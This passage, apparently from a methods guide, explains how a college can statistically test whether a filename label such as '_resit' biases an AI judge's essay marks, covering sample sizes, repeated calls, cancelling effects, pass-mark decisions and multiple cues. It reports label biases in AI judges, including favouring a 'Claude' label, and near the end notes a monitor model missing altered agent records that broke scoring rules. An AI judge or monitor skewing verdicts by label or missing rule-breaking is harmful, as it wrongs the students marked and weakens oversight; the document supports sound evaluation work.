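- k depends on the comparison. It is the sum of the squared weights that the comparison gives to each filename.

Popov's first comparison set the average of three AI names against the average of "Sergey" and the plain filename. The weights are therefore 1/3 for three filenames and 1/2 for two, so k = 3 × (1/3)² + 2 × (1/2)² = 5/6. This gives

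N = (5/6) × 0.536² × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 252

or 63 repetitions on each of four documents.

The college compares one filename with one other, so k is 2 and N rises to about 604. A pilot with its own judge might lower that number considerably. The standard errors in Popov's main study imply a σ of roughly 0.3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and 0.12 for GPT-6.1 Sol. With those values, the college would need about 190 scores per filename for either of the first two models and about 30 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many scores.

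### Repeated calls are not extra documents

The formula accounts only for randomness in the scores of the chosen documents. A thousand more calls on the same four essays would not show how "_resit" affects a fifth essay. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

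Suppose that the college's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 when the judge marks the same file repeatedly, and that the true effect of "_resit" varies between essays with a standard deviation of 0.2. The college can spend 1,200 calls in two ways:

| Design | Standard error if every call counts as independent | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 essays, 150 calls per filename | 0.017 | 0.10 |
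| 40 essays, 15 calls per filename | 0.017 | 0.036 |

The correct standard error is √((0.2² + 2 × 0.3² ÷ r) ÷ n), where n is the number of essays and r is the number of calls per filename on each essay. If "_resit" lowered the average by 0.1 points in the first design, the college might think the drop was almost six standard errors from zero when it was only one.

To avoid this mistake, the college should average the results of the calls for each essay under each filename, subtract one average from the other, and analyse the differences, one per essay. Kapetanovic and colleagues likewise based their margins of error on the number of texts rather than the number of scores. In Miller's examples from ordinary AI tests, ignoring the grouping of related questions made the standard error as little as a third of its correct size.

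Adding essays usually helps more than adding calls per essay. With five calls per filename, the college would need about 80 essays to detect a 0.1-point effect with 90% power ((0.2² + 2 × 0.3² ÷ 5) × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ 0.1²). Including the placebo and the second copy, that makes 1,600 calls, or about $5 at Popov's prices. If the college has no estimate of how much the effect varies, it can start from the calculation in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI judges of medical answers. Detecting an average difference of 0.3 standard deviations with 90% power takes about 119 pairs. For a judge that picks a winner, distinguishing a 65% win rate from 50% takes about 114 comparisons.

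Free software can do much of this work. *evalci* (2026) describes a package that calculates sample sizes and accounts for repeated calls. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) recommends simulating the planned experiment when a simple formula doesn't fit. Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a package that chooses a suitable method automatically and gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items. In his simulations, bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, were usually too narrow with fewer than 100 items. The intervals that Kapetanovic and colleagues calculated from 20 texts may therefore be too narrow.

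A label swap tests the judge's own behaviour, so its raw scores are the right data for a significance test. Arawjo warns researchers never to run such tests on a judge's raw scores, but that warning applies when the scores stand in for human judgments. The college needs human marks only if it also wants to know whether the label makes the judge less accurate.

### Effects that cancel out

If "_resit" raises the marks of five essays by 0.4 points and lowers those of five others by 0.4, the average effect is zero, but the filename still changes all ten students' marks. Similarly, in Popov's first study, Sonnet's average difference between the "Claude" label and rival AI names was small, but the difference was +0.75 on the exam answer and −0.56 on the book passage.

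The college should therefore also report how much the differences vary between essays. With five calls per filename and a standard deviation of 0.3 per score, chance alone would give the differences a standard deviation of about 0.19 (0.3 × √(2/5)). If the observed standard deviation is 0.28, the label's effect itself has a standard deviation of about 0.21 (√(0.28² − 0.19²)). The college can check the estimate for chance using the two copies of "essay.md", since the differences between them should have a standard deviation of only about 0.19.

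*LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tests how fairly language models judge court cases, uses a simpler measure that works for verdicts. It reports the share of documents whose outcome changes with the label, separately from the average bias. Some outcomes would change even if the label stayed the same, so the college should compare this share with the share that changes between the two identical copies.

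### Decisions near the pass mark

The number of decisions a label changes depends on how many scores are close to the pass mark, as well as on how far the label shifts them. Suppose the pass mark is 5.0 and the label "_resit" lowers every mark by 0.1. If 12 of 100 essays would otherwise get exactly 5.0, all 12 now fail. If the label instead lowered every mark by 0.5, but no essay would otherwise get between 5.0 and 5.4, nobody would fail because of it.

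Kapetanovic and colleagues' results show the same mismatch. When the judges saw information about earlier attempts, the average score Llama 3.2 3B gave fell more than three times as much as Gemma 2 9B's, but its acceptance rate fell about half as much.

The college should also test the decision it uses. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked each judge for a yes-or-no verdict but calculated acceptance from the score. A system that acts on the judge's yes or no could give different results.

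### Several cues at once

Suppose that the college's software also tells the judge the attempt number and the previous mark. Comparing a prompt that has both with a prompt that has neither would show their joint effect, but not which one to remove. Testing all four combinations separates them:

| | No attempt number | "Attempt 4" |
|---|---|---|
| No previous mark | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Previous mark of 3 | 6.4 | 5.9 |

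The attempt number alone lowers the average by 0.3 points and the previous mark alone by 0.1. Together they lower it by 0.6, which is 0.2 more than the sum of their separate effects. Two cues can also cancel each other. If a well-known author's name raised the mark by 0.3 and "_resit" lowered it by 0.3, a test that added both would show no change in the mark.

Testing cues separately requires more comparisons, which produce more false alarms. If 20 labels have no effect and the college tests each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the tests are independent). The college should choose its main comparison before collecting the scores and correct for the number of tests. *evalci* can make this correction automatically.

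### Reading the result

A label may still affect scores even if the measured shift isn't statistically significant. If the average shift is −0.02 points with a standard error of 0.05, the 95% interval runs from about −0.12 to +0.08. A college that would worry about a drop of 0.1 needs to test more essays before it can rule one out.

The shift is easier to interpret alongside the ordinary variation in the judge's scores. In Popov's first study, 95% of Sol's individual scores were between 0.32 below and 0.28 above its average for the same text and filename. For Sonnet, the range was 0.52 below to 0.72 above. A label effect of 0.1 is small by comparison, but unlike random variation, which affects all students alike, the effect of "_resit" falls only on those retaking the assignment.

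Users can also compare the shift a label causes with the gap between the judge's scores for good and bad work. If the judge's scores average 6.8 for essays that teachers consider good and 4.8 for those they consider poor, a 0.1-point shift is 5% of the gap. If the averages are 6.0 and 5.7, the same shift is a third of the gap, and the judge's failure to tell good essays from poor ones is a bigger problem than the label.

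A college without enough poor essays can add faults to good ones and check whether the scores fall. Dev and colleagues did this with records of AI agents' actions, and Claude Opus 4.5 recognised only 11 of 16 records altered to break the scoring rules. A person should check the altered essays first, because a language model made the alterations in that study and people had to correct 14 of the 16.

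Popov points out that whether the bias is worth fixing depends on how much the wrong decisions harm the people who use the judge and the people whose work it marks. Suppose the label makes the judge wrongly fail 12 more and wrongly pass 4 fewer of every 1,000 resit essays. If the college puts the cost of a wrongful fail at £200 and of a wrongful pass at £50, the label costs £2,200 (12 × 200 − 4 × 50), far more than it would cost to remove "_resit" from the filenames. With a monitor, a missed harmful action may do thousands of times as much harm as a false alarm, so even a rare change in the monitor's verdict can matter.

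The result applies only to the set-up the college tested. The college should repeat the test when it changes the judge model, the prompt or how files reach the judge.
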